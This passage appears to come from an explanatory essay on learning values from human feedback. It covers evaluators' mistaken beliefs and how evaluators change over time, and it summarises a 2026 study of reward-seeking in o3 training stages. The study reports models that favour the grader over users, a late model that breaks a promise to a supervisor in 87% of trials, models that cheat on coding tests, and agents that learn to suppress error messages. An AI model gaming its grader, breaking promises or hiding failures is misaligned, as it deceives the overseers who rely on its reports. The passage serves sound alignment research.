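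That inference requires knowing that the reviewer missed the first flaw. Lang and Forré show that the designers can use an inexact model of the reviewer's beliefs if it is flexible enough to represent the true values and the feedback they produce, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about those values within the model. The two conditions can conflict, because a more flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity. Lang and Forré propose, so far only in theory, building the belief model from a large pretrained AI model, whose internal representations may translate easily into the concepts people use.

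Beliefs could also explain the split vote on the cancer answer. The four who chose B may value honesty as much as the six who chose A, but expect a bare number to make patients give up treatment. If they are wrong about that, a response model that corrects for beliefs would count their votes towards A. This correction would be reasonable if the annotators were providing evidence, but it would overrule them if they had the authority to decide.

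### Evaluators who change

People may also learn or change their minds while they give feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* states that earlier work assumed a fixed pattern of behaviour. A response model that makes this assumption can distort the learned values when people's behaviour changes, even if their values stay the same.

Suppose an annotator prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one in 60% of trials in January and 88% in March. The annotator could have become more consistent, with β rising from 0.2 to 1 while the score gap stayed at 2, or could have come to value bluntness more, with the gap rising from 0.4 to 2 while β stayed at 1. A model that assumes β = 1 and pools equal numbers of trials from both months would estimate a gap of about 1.0 from the combined rate of 74%. Under either explanation, that is about half the true March gap of 2.

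Comparisons on other topics would help distinguish these explanations. If the annotator's skill improved equally on every topic, all their log-odds would grow fivefold and no preference would reverse. A reversal suggests their values or beliefs changed. Growth in log-odds on one topic alone is harder to interpret, because people can gain expertise in a single subject. Designers could track β more directly by giving annotators monthly questions with known answers.

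Moods raise a similar problem. Lang and colleagues assume the evaluator doesn't change, but they cite work by Kausik and colleagues (2024) in which people's choices depend on a hidden state, something like an emotion, that changes over time.

Changes in evaluators also affect which behaviour training rewards. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, hiding errors is no longer advantageous once the evaluator's suspicion of a silent log exceeds 5/6 (about 83%). An evaluator who had just discovered a few hidden failures might cross that threshold, and feedback from before and after the discovery would then favour different behaviour.

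Even with a model that tracked these changes perfectly, the designers would still have to decide which month's values to use. Under extension, March is better if the annotator has spent the time learning the designers' standards. Under authority, the choice depends on why the annotator's values changed. A view that someone reached by thinking about many cases seems to deserve more weight than one they picked up from months of reading a persuasive chatbot.

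### When the system learns what the grader wants

A separate problem can arise in the policy that developers train with the value model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a system's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the system's outputs, such as a learned value model or a program that runs tests. A system that tries to help users and one that tries to score well with its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards helping users.

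To test whether a model's grader or its users influence it more, the researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If each copy tends to write in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the grader has more influence than the users. The swap separates two influences that normally coincide, much as swapping search results separates the effect of relevance from that of position. Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough, because a helpful model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

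Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's behavior favored the grader more at later stages when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less between stages when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties.

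They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
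|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model kept its promise mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives a simpler example. When a request for a random odd number came with some stray text about a grader that rewards even ones, a late-stage model answered 4.

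Two further tests support the method. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tests. Compared with the original models, their preference for the grader's style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one case and from 2 to 15 in the other. The researchers also trained models to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

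The trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets. The invented documents described an automatic code grader, so the study doesn't directly show how a system would treat a value model learned from people.

Even if joint learning worked perfectly and the value model scored every answer as people would want, a reward-seeking policy could earn the same scores in training as one that shared people's values. Developers could not tell from the scores which one they had. The two might behave differently once no grader was present, or if the reward-seeking policy misjudged what the grader would reward. Penalizing bad behaviour might not help, because the policy could learn only what the grader rewards in that setting.

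Deceptive inflation does not require such awareness. An agent can learn to suppress error messages because doing so earned more reward. A value model that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs could sometimes remove that incentive. To detect reward-seeking, developers have to test the trained policy itself, for example by changing what it believes about its grader.
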